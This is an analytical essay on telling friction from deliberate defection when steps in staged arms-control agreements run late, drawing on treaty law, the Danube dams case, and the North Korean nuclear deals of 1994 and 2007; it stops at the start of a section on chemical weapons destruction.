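# Late performance under staged arms-control and AI compute agreements: telling breach from ordinary delay

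## What a staged agreement is, and when lateness counts as breach

In a staged agreement, the parties act in dated steps, and one side's next step often depends on the other side's last one. Rivals use staged agreements for arms control, and some people now propose them for limiting the computing power used to train AI systems. The steps often run late, and the other side then has to judge whether it faces friction or defection. Friction is delay caused by cost, technical trouble, law, bureaucracy or third parties, when the late side still intends to perform. Defection is a decision not to perform, or to gain from the agreement while withholding one's own part.

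In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build two linked sets of locks and power plants on the Danube, and in February 1989 they signed a protocol to speed up the work. Three months later Hungary stopped work on its dam at Nagymaros until the authorities had finished studies due by 31 July. In July it extended the stop to 31 October and halted work at a second site. Hungary maintained that it had delayed certain works but had never suspended the treaty. Czechoslovakia called the same conduct a fundamental breach. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice as *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*. The court's ruling is described below, after the rules it had to apply.

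### Why rivals split a bargain into steps

Suppose a bargain has ten rounds. In each round, each side gives up something worth 6 to itself and 10 to the other, in arbitrary units, so a completed round leaves both sides 4 better off. If they exchanged everything at once, whoever moved first would risk 60 on the other's good faith, whereas exchanging in rounds limits that risk to 6 at a time.

The rounds also change what a party gains by cheating. A party that takes the other's contribution and withholds its own saves 6, but if the other side then stops, it loses the 4 it would have earned in every later round. With two or more rounds left, it loses at least 8, so it gains by cheating only when one round or none remains. In strict game theory, though, if both sides foresee cheating in round nine, they have no reason to perform in round eight, and so on back to the start. Real parties escape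 this only if they value something beyond the last round, such as trade or reputation, or if each is unsure what kind of partner the other is.

Staged agreements also use steps because neither government knows at signature whether its rival means to perform. Each milestone is a step with a date and a test of whether the party has done it, so the other side has something to observe. The date lets the other side see when a party has missed a step. Without one, an undone step tells an observer almost nothing, because the party can always say it is coming.

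Whether a party meets its deadlines is a weaker test of its intentions than it looks. A party that plans to cheat has good reason to complete the early steps on time if they require little of it, then defect when a step requires a large concession. A party that means to perform may well be late on the steps that are hard to carry out. Delay by one side can also cause delay by the other. If one side's fuel deliveries depend on the other side's dismantling work, a six-month delay in dismantling also delays the fuel by six months, and each side can then point to the other's missed date.

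### What a missed date can be

A missed date can be any of these:

- An excused delay: the party is late, and a rule in the agreement or in general international law relieves it of responsibility.
- An unexcused but minor violation: the party has no legal excuse, but the agreement can still achieve its purpose.
- A material breach: the party has repudiated the treaty, or violated a provision essential to its purpose.
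- A concealed defection that lateness happens to reveal: the party had already decided not to perform, and the overdue step is where outsiders first notice.

The categories overlap, because excuse and materiality are legal conclusions while defection is a matter of intention. A government that means to comply can still commit a material breach if its contractor fails on the one step the treaty exists for, and one that doesn't can stay inside an agreed extension for years. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) argues that an intention to breach is not itself a breach if no act follows from it, and adds that nobody has an objective measure of intent.

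The same group found that most compliance disputes involve ambiguous conduct rather than flagrant cheating. Parties interpret a clause or the same evidence differently, or miss a deadline for reasons outside their control. One case is a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American authorities, going by their experience at the Nevada test site, judged that some Soviet tests may have exceeded the cap. European authorities thought the same seismic signals were consistent with it. The rock under Nevada absorbs much more of a blast's energy than the rock under the Soviet site, so the American method had largely overestimated the Soviet explosions. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each hosted a calibration explosion with instruments on site. A government can make the same mistake about a schedule if it judges a rival's slow programme by how fast its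 own engineers would have finished.

### The law of breach, excuse and countermeasures

When a party misses a treaty deadline, the law of treaties determines whether the treaty still binds, and the law of state responsibility determines who has committed a wrong and what the injured side may do about it.

The central text on material breach is Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a material breach as either a repudiation that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. In a treaty with many parties, the others must agree unanimously to terminate it or suspend it collectively. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and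 the offender. Any party may suspend its own performance if one state's breach radically changes the position of all, a rule that fits disarmament treaties well because each state's restraint depends on everyone else's. If the treaty has its own provisions on breach, those still apply.

This definition does not include the length of the delay. A three-year delay may be minor and a one-week delay material, depending on how much the treaty's purpose relies on the step and its date. The GCSP group also warned that a record of non-compliance on apparently small matters, such as turning away an inspector, could amount to a material breach. A material breach does not end the treaty automatically. The injured party must invoke the breach, notify the other side and, except in cases of special urgency, allow three months for objections.

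Excuses for late performance come mainly from the law of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law. Lawyers treat most of its articles as a statement of customary international law, though the articles are not a treaty. Article 23 allows a state to plead force majeure when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes performance materially impossible. The state cannot plead it if its own conduct produced the situation or if it had accepted the risk. Difficulty in performing is not enough, even when a political or economic crisis causes it.

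So most friction is no legal excuse. A parliament that cuts the budget, a permit that takes two years or a contractor that goes bankrupt can delay a government that fully intends to perform, but none of these makes performance materially impossible. When diplomats drafted the Vienna Convention, they considered a proposal to let a state end or suspend a treaty if serious financial difficulties kept it from making payments. According to the International Court of Justice, the delegates recognised that such difficulties could excuse non-performance but refused to make them a ground for ending or suspending a treaty. Negotiators who expect friction therefore have to write relief into the text, as the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with its rules for extending destruction deadlines.

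An unexcused delay is often a continuing breach. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, such a breach lasts for as long as the conduct continues and remains out of line with the obligation. The duty to perform continues after the missed date. Late performance ends the breach and removes the ground for further countermeasures, but it does not undo the injury already done.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that is permitted in response to another state's wrongful act. Under the conditions listed by the International Court of Justice, the measure must respond to a prior wrongful act and be directed at the state that committed it. The injured state must first have called on that state to stop or to make reparation. The measure's effects must be commensurate with the injury, and its purpose must be to bring the other state back to performance, so it must be reversible. The 2001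 articles also require the injured state to give notice and offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent measures.

Reciprocal suspension means withholding one's own step because the other side has not taken the step it was tied to. In a staged agreement, it can have any of several legal grounds. If the text makes one step conditional on another, the party that waits has not breached the agreement. If the text has no such condition, the party may still withhold its step as a countermeasure, even against a minor violation, provided that its response is proportionate. Suspending the treaty itself under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a material breach. Governments in a dispute seldom say which ground they are relying on. This matters a good deal because a party that overclaims becomes a violator itself, as both governments did in the Danube dispute.

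### What the judges decided about the Danube dams

The two governments had changed their timetable before, through protocols that slowed the work in 1983 and sped it up in 1989. Both accepted in court that the texts were flexible but did not let one signatory suspend the work or adopt a new schedule alone. The judges rejected Hungary's claim that it had suspended work without suspending the treaty itself. They held that its conduct could only be read as unwillingness to comply with at least some of the treaty's provisions.

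Hungary's main defence was necessity, a plea that lets a state escape responsibility when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Without deciding whose science was better, the judges accepted that the river's environment was an essential interest but not that the peril was established or imminent in 1989, when a committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences was saying that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects. Hungary also had other means of protecting that interest, some of them more expensive, such as discharging gravel below the dam to prevent erosion or purifying river water for Budapest. Talks already under way might also have extended some of the time limits.

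They also held that Hungary had helped bring the situation about, because it asked for slower work in 1983 and faster work in 1989, then stopped work three months later. They noted that Hungary was going through profound political change and might have found it unusually hard to coordinate different points of view, but this friction did not change the result.

Czechoslovakia responded with a substitute dam, known as Variant C, entirely on its own territory. It had warned Hungary in October 1989 that it might do this. It began construction in November 1991, then closed the river in October 1992 and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into its own canal. The judges held that the construction was lawful, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned it, but that the diversion was unlawful. They accepted that the diversion was a response to a wrongful act by Hungary and that it followed many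 requests for Hungary to resume work. But they found it disproportionate as a countermeasure, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of an equitable share. They therefore did not decide whether the measure was reversible.

On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty, largely because of Variant C. The judges called this premature, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted any water and so had committed no breach that Hungary could invoke. They added that Hungary's own earlier wrongful conduct would have barred it from terminating anyway. The treaty therefore remained in force despite both parties' violations. In its announcement of the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court told the two sides to compensate each other and negotiate in good faith.

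The court noted in its judgment that Czechoslovakia could have invoked Hungary's abandonment of the works as a ground for ending the treaty, but chose not to because ending it would have brought the dams no closer to completion. Termination is the law's strongest response to a breach, but it is of little use to a party that still wants what it was promised.

### When the text is a political commitment

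Some staged agreements are joint statements or declarations that are not legally binding. Missing a date in one of these breaches no legal obligation, so Article 60, force majeure and the limits on countermeasures do not apply. The other side may stop its own steps whenever it likes, so long as it breaks no separate legal duty. It need not show that the failure was material or keep its response proportionate. The late party has no recognised list of excuses to rely on and can only try to persuade the other side that its explanation is true.

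Parties can still keep such commitments well. The GCSP group cited the Vienna Documents, a series of European political arrangements on military exercises and similar matters, and thought that compliance with such texts can be as good as with a treaty. It attributed this to the texts being mainly regional or among like-minded states. That explanation does not apply between adversaries, so I would not extend the finding to them.

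The two kinds of text differ less in practice than in law, because arms-control treaties almost never let one party take another to court for a binding ruling. The GCSP group knew of none that did. Hungary and Slovakia got their judgment only because they signed a special agreement to ask for one. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that in American treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, each side evaluates the evidence itself and takes its concerns to a joint commission, and that the assessments are almost always a matter of judgment.

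### Two explanations of non-compliance

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes started from the view that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most noncompliance to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. On this view, a late party usually needs clarification or help, and punishment is mostly irrelevant.

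George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a high rate of compliance may only show that states promise what they were going to do anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat and need stronger enforcement. If each contribution in the ten-round bargain took 9 from the party making it instead of 6, and was still worth 10, each completed round would earn only 1 and withholding would save 9. A party would then gain by cheating in every round after the first unless someone added a penalty.

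The history of nuclear arms control gives Downs and his colleagues a good deal of support. Podvig and Woolf observe that some of the treaties often just confirmed force plans the two sides would probably have adopted anyway. By the time the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, the Soviet Union had already cut its programme back and the US Senate had come close to cutting off funding for the American one. Complying with a limit like that is weak evidence of willingness to make sacrifices.

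The one flagrant violation of that treaty is harder for the Chayes view to explain. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union defended it as a space-tracking station but later admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf report that its builders chose the site for convenience, so neither incapacity nor real ambiguity explains the violation. They also doubt that the radar had much military value, which makes it a poor example of cheating for advantage too. The Soviet return to compliance seems more like a result of enforcement. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, says that one main reason the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar was to keep the United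 States from leaving the treaty.

Deep agreements are the real test, but they are hard to interpret because depth depends on what a state would have done otherwise, which nobody observes. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) eliminated thousands of warheads, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut those on long-range missiles and bombers by close to 50 per cent. Both sides carried out the reductions. But most experts, as Podvig and Woolf report, think that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had changed first. If so, both countries may have wanted the cuts by the time they signed, which would make the treaties shallower than they look.

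The later collapse of the INF treaty fits either theory. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which would be defection from a demanding promise. Stefanovich, putting the Russian case, replies that Moscow had complained about American target missiles as early as 1999, and that the commission set up to resolve such questions did not meet between 2003 and 2016. On the Chayes view, this is a very clear case of neglected management. But the commission may have stopped meeting because the parties no longer cared enough about the treaty, in which case the lapse was a symptom of the treaty's decline.

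Some broader evidence tends to support the Chayes side. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, scored 19 agreements on conventional forces since 1918. Only three gave the body running the agreement any power to enforce it, and one of those three was scored a full success, compared with eight of the other sixteen. Success was much more closely associated with the involvement of outside states. Eight of the nine agreements that had it succeeded fully, compared with one of the ten that didn't. Still, 19 cases scored by one author are weak evidence, and some of the scores are debatable. For example, the 2008 peace plan for Georgia counts as a success, although Russian troops stayed in Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The successes also include the demilitarised Åland Islands and Svalbard, where the parties may have had little to give up. Downs and his colleagues would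 say that such cases prove their point. States can also punish one another without giving any organisation the power to do so.

I think the enforcement argument better explains what keeps states to a burdensome promise, and the Chayes argument better explains why any particular date slips. In 2004, for example, the United Nations Security Council required every state to put controls on weapons of mass destruction and called for reports on what each had done, with the first due by 28 October that year. The GCSP group found that 62 states had still not reported by 2006. It is hard to believe that all 62 were hiding weapons programmes. Many probably lacked the staff or the interest to report, and states that filed nothing faced little consequence, so the result is consistent with both theories.

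A party that is late because it lacks capacity should speed up once someone supplies the money or the engineers, while one that lacks the will should speed up when the penalty rises. But the milestones that matter most in arms control, such as destroying a stockpile or giving up a reactor, are technically hard and also require a party to give up a strategic advantage, so either explanation would predict delay there.

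## North Korea: late reactors, late fuel oil and a delayed bank transfer

Under a 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea, North Korea had to give up its route to a nuclear bomb, and the United States had to get two power reactors built in a country with which it had no diplomatic relations.

The deal arose from a dispute over plutonium. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, IAEA inspectors concluded that it had done so several times since 1989. North Korea would not let the inspectors settle the question, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised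 not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and North Korea ended the crisis by signing the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

### Who owed what, and when

North Korea agreed to exchange its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for weapons, for light-water reactors. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, explains that the waste from light-water reactors is harder to divert to weapons and that North Korea would have had to buy the fuel abroad. These were the main steps, as they stand in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994):

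| Who | Step | Date | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants, under IAEA monitoring | Within one month | American assurances on reactors and oil |
| United States | Arrange heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy | Start within three months, rising to 500,000 tons a year until the first new reactor is finished | The freeze |
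| United States | Make "best efforts" to conclude a reactor supply contract | Within six months | Forming an international consortium |
| United States | Arrange light-water reactors of about 2,000 megawatts in total | "Target date" of 2003 | Consortium finance, and North Korean compliance with inspections before key parts arrive |
| Both | Reduce barriers to trade and investment | Within three months | Nothing stated |
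| Both | Open liaison offices, then exchange ambassadors | None | Technical talks, then progress on each side's concerns |
| United States | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | None | Nothing stated |
| North Korea | Resume inspections at sites outside the freeze | On conclusion of the supply contract | The supply contract |
| North Korea | Comply fully with IAEA inspections, including on past plutonium | When much of the reactor project is complete, before key nuclear parts arrive | Progress in construction |
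| North Korea | Dismantle the frozen plants | When the reactor project is complete | The reactors |
| North Korea | Stay in the NPT and take steps towards a denuclearised peninsula | Continuous | Nothing stated |

North Korea's one early obligation was exact and easy to check, whereas the Americans promised to make arrangements, use their best efforts and work toward a target. The looser wording suited the US government, which needed money from Congress and its allies, but it left North Korea with few clauses that it could show the Americans had broken. The difficult steps for North Korea, inspections and dismantling, came last and depended on progress with the reactors, so any delay in construction postponed them too.

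The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, later told senators that government lawyers kept correcting him when he called the text an agreement, and said it was not binding. On that view, neither side could accuse the other of a material breach under treaty law. But Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances*, personally promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would seek to provide reactors from the United States, subject to congressional approval.

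### How the oil fell behind

North Korea met its first date. IAEA inspectors visited between 23 and 28 November 1994 and confirmed that the working plants had shut down and that construction of two larger reactors had stopped. The United States sent the first 50,000 tons of oil in January 1995, using a Defense Department emergency fund. In March the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to finance the reactors and buy the rest of the oil. The record of deliveries comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999):

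| Due by | Metric tons delivered | Deliveries ended | Cost, million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1995 | 150,393 | October 1995 | 15.8 |
| 21 October 1996 | 500,000 | October 1996 | 67.4 |
| 21 October 1997 | 500,327 | January 1998 | 65.0 |
| 21 October 1998 | 499,910 | February 1999 | 48.7 |

The funding trouble began in January 1995, when Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute 20 to 30 million dollars a year and other countries to pay the rest. Even if the United States gave 30 million, the others would have had to give 37 million for the 1996 oil alone. American diplomats approached 37 countries, but by mid-1998 all the other donors together had given about 73 million dollars in more than three years. Kuwait refused several times. The European Union joined KEDO in 1997 and contributed 15 million dollars a year, but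 a gap remained.

Congress was also an obstacle, though less directly than the usual account suggests. Republicans, who were largely hostile to the deal, won both houses within weeks of the signing. But at a hearing in July 1998, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the Republican chairman, Craig Thomas, said that as far as he could learn, Congress had granted every request for oil money in full. He suspected that the administration had given Congress too low a figure at the start, or that other countries had broken their promises. Rust Deming, the State Department official who testified, conceded that the 1995 estimate had been too optimistic. The administration had asked for only $35 million for the next year, which Thomas said would not cover the cost of the oil.

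KEDO filled the gap by borrowing, and its debts then slowed later deliveries. It began 1998 owing 47 million dollars for oil already delivered, so that year's funding also had to cover the previous year's oil. By the July hearing, it had shipped 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due by October. Irregular shipping caused further delay. In October 1996 KEDO delivered 103,500 tons, more than a fifth of the year's total, to ports with little storage, and in other months it sent nothing. Ships waiting to unload cost it about 3 million dollars over the period. North Korea added to the delays by changing delivery locations at the last minute.

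Deliveries became steadier after that, because members gave more and oil became cheaper. The price including freight fell from over $136 a ton in October 1996 to under $86 in February 1999. KEDO then gave North Korea its first provisional delivery schedule, but warned that the timing depended on the legislatures that provided the money. By August the price had risen to $123, and a KEDO official expected the organization to be nearly $10 million short.

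### How the reactors fell behind

The supply contract was due in April 1995, but KEDO and North Korea didn't conclude it until 15 December. Much of the argument was about the reactors' nationality. South Korea was to pay 70 per cent of an estimated 4.6 billion dollars and wanted the reactors called Korean. North Korea at first refused South Korean reactors altogether, then insisted on calling them American. The negotiators settled on a technical description of the reactor type.

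KEDO and North Korea also had to negotiate eight protocols on matters that friendly governments would have taken for granted. For example, KEDO had to get its identity cards accepted as passports because its founders had no diplomatic relations with North Korea. The site had none of the infrastructure the project needed, so KEDO built a port, roads and housing, and removed four million cubic metres of rock and soil.

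In September 1996 a North Korean submarine carrying infiltrators ran aground on the South Korean coast. South Korea suspended its part in the project until North Korea expressed regret at the end of December. Workers broke ground in August 1997. A year later North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and the Japanese government froze its contribution of about a billion dollars for about seven weeks. The freeze delayed the agreement on sharing costs.

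North Korea caused both incidents, but they account for only a small part of the delay, since the two suspensions lasted less than six months in total. In July 1998 KEDO's director hoped to sign the main construction contract by the end of the year, but KEDO did not sign it until December 1999. The South Korean builder then expected to finish the first reactor in 2007 and the second in 2008, as the Acronym Institute reported. The first reactor was therefore already about four years behind schedule.

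KEDO's members also delayed the work over matters unrelated to North Korea. Aoki describes Japanese officials objecting to the name "East Sea" in an environmental report, because Japan calls it the Sea of Japan. Japan also hesitated over money when an American industry body asked for US standards for concrete anchors, because it did not want to set a precedent for construction at home. In 2001 North Korea withdrew its workers to demand higher pay, and KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan, which cost more than the raise would have.

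KEDO poured the first concrete on 7 August 2002. Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that by then the reactors were generally not expected to be ready until well after 2010. Even a finished reactor could not have supplied power, because North Korea's grid could not carry one unit's output. Upgrading the grid would have cost more than a billion dollars, and no KEDO member wanted to pay. Nobody had settled who would compensate the victims of an accident.

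Progress towards normal relations was equally slow. The two sides were to reduce trade barriers by January 1995, but Gallucci described the early American measures as minimal. A broad easing of American sanctions took effect only in June 2000. The liaison offices never opened. Deming blamed North Korea, which would not let the Americans supply their office by road from South Korea.

### The enrichment accusation and the collapse

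Many observers took a senior American envoy's presence at the concrete-pouring ceremony as a sign of support for the deal, according to Kerr (2002), *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor*. Two months later James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, which is another way to make a bomb, without a reactor or plutonium. American officials reported that the North Koreans admitted the programme, but North Korea later denied having done so.

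It is less clear that enrichment broke the Agreed Framework than the accusation suggested. The freeze covered the graphite-moderated reactors and related plants, and the public text does not mention enrichment. But North Korea had promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced enrichment plants, and a secret programme is hard to reconcile with that promise. The obligation was continuous and had no deadline, so North Korea could break it without missing a milestone.

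The agreement then collapsed within three months. According to KEDO, its board decided in November 2002 to stop the oil shipments starting in December. North Korea expelled the IAEA inspectors at the end of that month, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and restarted the plants at Yongbyon, the main site of the freeze. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006, citing North Korea's continued failure to carry out its side of the supply contract.

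Later evidence confirmed that North Korea had tried to enrich uranium, but not how large the effort was in 2002. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. That is enough to copy the design but far too few to enrich uranium for a bomb. In early 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that US intelligence agencies had high confidence that North Korea had sought the capability but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. In November 2010 North Korean engineers showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges, but North Korea could have built most of that plant after 2002.

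### American bad faith, North Korean cheating, or hedging

People who blame the United States argue that it never meant to deliver, and some say that its officials expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were due. The slow easing of sanctions and the low budget requests fit this view, but the oil shipments don't. KEDO went 47 million dollars into debt to ship oil and delivered virtually every ton owed for each year through 1998, which a party trying to gain by withholding would be unlikely to do.

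American officials treated the amount of fuel oil as the obligation and the date as approximate. When Senator John Kerry asked Deming in 1998 about the October deadline, Deming answered that the government could probably allow a little slippage. Kerry asked why the government would want any slippage with a country it was trying to win over. North Korea cared a good deal about dates, and its officials pressed KEDO to name a specific date for each delivery and to publish a schedule for future years.

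The enrichment programme supports the view that North Korea cheated from the start, but how strongly depends on when the programme began. KEDO first missed an October oil deadline in 1997, so late oil cannot explain a commitment to enrichment made in 1995 or 1996. A commitment made in 1998, after a year of complaints, may have been a reaction to the delay. The evidence on timing is too imprecise to settle the question. The Wikipedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department until 2000, as saying that the United States knew of the cheating from 1998. It also includes an account that puts the start in the "mid- or late-1990s".

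The eight-year freeze counts against the simplest version of this view. Gallucci estimated in 1998 that without the freeze, the plants would probably have produced enough plutonium for about ten weapons by then. North Korea would not have given that up for fuel oil if it had only wanted bombs quickly, but it might well have done so if it wanted the benefits of the deal and some insurance against its failure.

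There is direct evidence of such insurance. North Korea told the IAEA that it had to run certain equipment in its plutonium-separation plant regularly so that it would work if the Agreed Framework collapsed. The agency allowed this for a short time each month, with inspectors watching. North Korea also refused to let the inspectors monitor its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made. It argued that the agreement left that question to a later stage, and its reading of the timetable had some basis.

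The Americans also had protection, since under the agreement they could withhold the key reactor parts until North Korea satisfied the inspectors. The Militant, a socialist weekly, reported that KEDO's director, Charles Kartman, warned in August 2002 that without inspections the North Koreans would be left with a hole in the ground and a lot of concrete.

Delay made both sides hedge more. GAO noted in 1998 that delays to the reactors would also delay inspections, and the IAEA had warned since 1995 that it might lose the chance to verify North Korea's past production unless it and North Korea soon agreed on how to preserve the evidence. So the Americans grew less sure of what North Korea was hiding, and the North Koreans had less reason to think the reactors would ever run. After eight years the plutonium plants were still intact, and North Korea could restart them within months.

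38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that a nearly finished reactor would have given the Americans leverage, because Kim Jong Il would have had to choose between electricity and his weapons programme. This is plausible, but North Korea would also have had to account for its past plutonium, a demand it had already resisted at the risk of war. Faster construction would have forced the decision earlier without making North Korea any more likely to choose electricity.

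Hedging by both sides explains more of the record than either side's accusation of bad faith, because it accounts for both the eight-year freeze and the secret work that went on during it. Nobody has shown that delivering the fuel oil and reactors on time would have prevented the enrichment programme.

### The 2007 deal and the money in Macau

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. On 13 February 2007 it reached a new agreement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The steps in this agreement were much smaller. Within 60 days North Korea was to shut down and seal Yongbyon and readmit the IAEA, and the others were to supply 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. In a later phase North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable its plants in return for the equivalent of another 950,000 tons.

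The reactor was still running when the 14 April deadline passed, because of a dispute over frozen bank accounts that the February agreement did not mention. In September 2005 the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the Macau authorities had frozen about $25 million in North Korean accounts. The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, had separately promised to resolve the dispute within 30 days of the February agreement.

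He could not keep that promise on time, even though both governments wanted the money transferred. In March the Treasury barred American banks from dealing with Banco Delta Asia but left Macau free to release the accounts. The two governments planned to send the funds to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, but the bank would not accept them. Macau unblocked the accounts in April. North Korea still insisted on a transfer through the banking system, which would also have shown that other banks could deal with the country again. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank passed the money to a Russian commercial bank, and in mid-July North Korea shut Yongbyon.

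North Korea was therefore about three months late because of a reciprocal suspension. Its later conduct supports its explanation. If the money had been a pretext, North Korea could easily have found another obstacle in June, but it performed within about three weeks of receiving the funds. Still, it gave up little by shutting an old reactor that it could restart, so the others learned more about why North Korea was late than about whether it would disarm.

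### Disablement, oil and the late declaration

In October 2007 the six governments agreed that by 31 December North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon, which meant making them slow to restart, and provide a complete and correct declaration of its nuclear programmes. In parallel, the United States would move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. American technicians began disabling the plants in November and finished most of the work by the end of the year.

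The slowest task was removing about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor. Some of the delay was technical, since crews had to clean the storage pond and handle the fuel safely. During 2008, however, North Korea deliberately cut the number of rods it removed each day, complaining that the oil was late. Unlike in the 1990s, the oil was late because each side was slowing down in response to the other. Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that the United States had delivered all of its 200,000 tons by mid-December 2008, while other suppliers seemed to be adjusting their shipments to North Korea's progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009) identified those suppliers as China and South Korea.

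North Korea handed over its declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. The declaration covered plutonium, while a separate, confidential understanding between North Korea and the United States dealt with enrichment. President Bush announced the same day that he would take North Korea off the terrorism list. He could have done so from August, but the United States held back because it wanted an agreed way to verify the declaration. North Korea stopped disabling the plants and began preparing to restart them. The United States removed North Korea from the list in October, and disabling resumed. The talks broke down over verification in December, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

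Both deals broke down over how much outsiders could check, but the short steps of the 2007 deal brought the parties to that question in less than two years. The 1994 deal made the question wait on construction of the reactors, and the parties never reached the stage at which North Korea had to answer it.

### What an observer could have known at each missed date

In October 1997 an outsider could quite easily have seen why the oil was late. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported at the time that KEDO was short of money and that North Korea's ports were poor. It said North Korea had publicly issued only a stiff reminder, perhaps because the country had contributed to the delay. The group expected the last of the oil in early December, but a shipping list printed with the 1998 Senate hearing shows tankers delivering it on 15 and 19 January.

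That list also contradicts Deming's statement to the senators that the United States had not always met the October deadline but had met the calendar-year one. About 44,000 tons of the 1997 oil arrived after the year had ended. Someone comparing the two could have concluded that American officials were playing down their lateness, although the list would also have confirmed that the oil did arrive.

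Outsiders could not have learned from the milestones whether North Korea had a secret programme. At the same hearing, Deming testified that North Korea was keeping its basic commitments, and the IAEA's reports supported him on the frozen plants. When Thomas asked whether North Korea might be working at undeclared sites, Gallucci answered "absolutely" and recalled how much inspectors had found in Iraq after the 1991 war. If Wit's account is right, American officials learned of the enrichment that same year and then had to judge North Korea on a violation they did not disclose, while the public debate was about oil and reactors.

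Observers learned nothing new when the reactors missed their 2003 target date. The construction contract of December 1999 had already scheduled the first reactor for 2007, and the collapse of the agreement had made the schedule irrelevant. An observer would have learned far more about how the deal was going by asking in 1998 whether anyone was paying for a new electricity grid.

The missed April 2007 deadline was the easiest to identify as a delay rather than a breach. Both governments blamed the delayed bank transfer, journalists could follow the money from bank to bank, and North Korea had said what it would do when the transfer went through. No information that came out later changed that conclusion.

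The missing declaration at the end of 2007 was much harder to judge. Outsiders could see that technicians were at work and that the oil was late, and both suggested that the process was slow but continuing. They could not see how much North Korea would leave out of the declaration. Hecker's visit in 2010 showed that enrichment had been the more important subject, and a declaration limited to plutonium would have been just as incomplete if it had arrived on time.

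## Chemical weapons: destruction deadlines missed by the United States, Russia and Syria

Unlike the North Korean deals, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for a party that needs more time. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and a member with a stockpile must declare it and destroy it on a fixed schedule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to watch the destruction. The member states meet there each year as a Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council.

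The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stockpiles, both missed the last date the treaty allowed. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Syria, which joined in 2013, gave up its declared chemicals less than five months late, but it had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons.

### The schedule and its one extension

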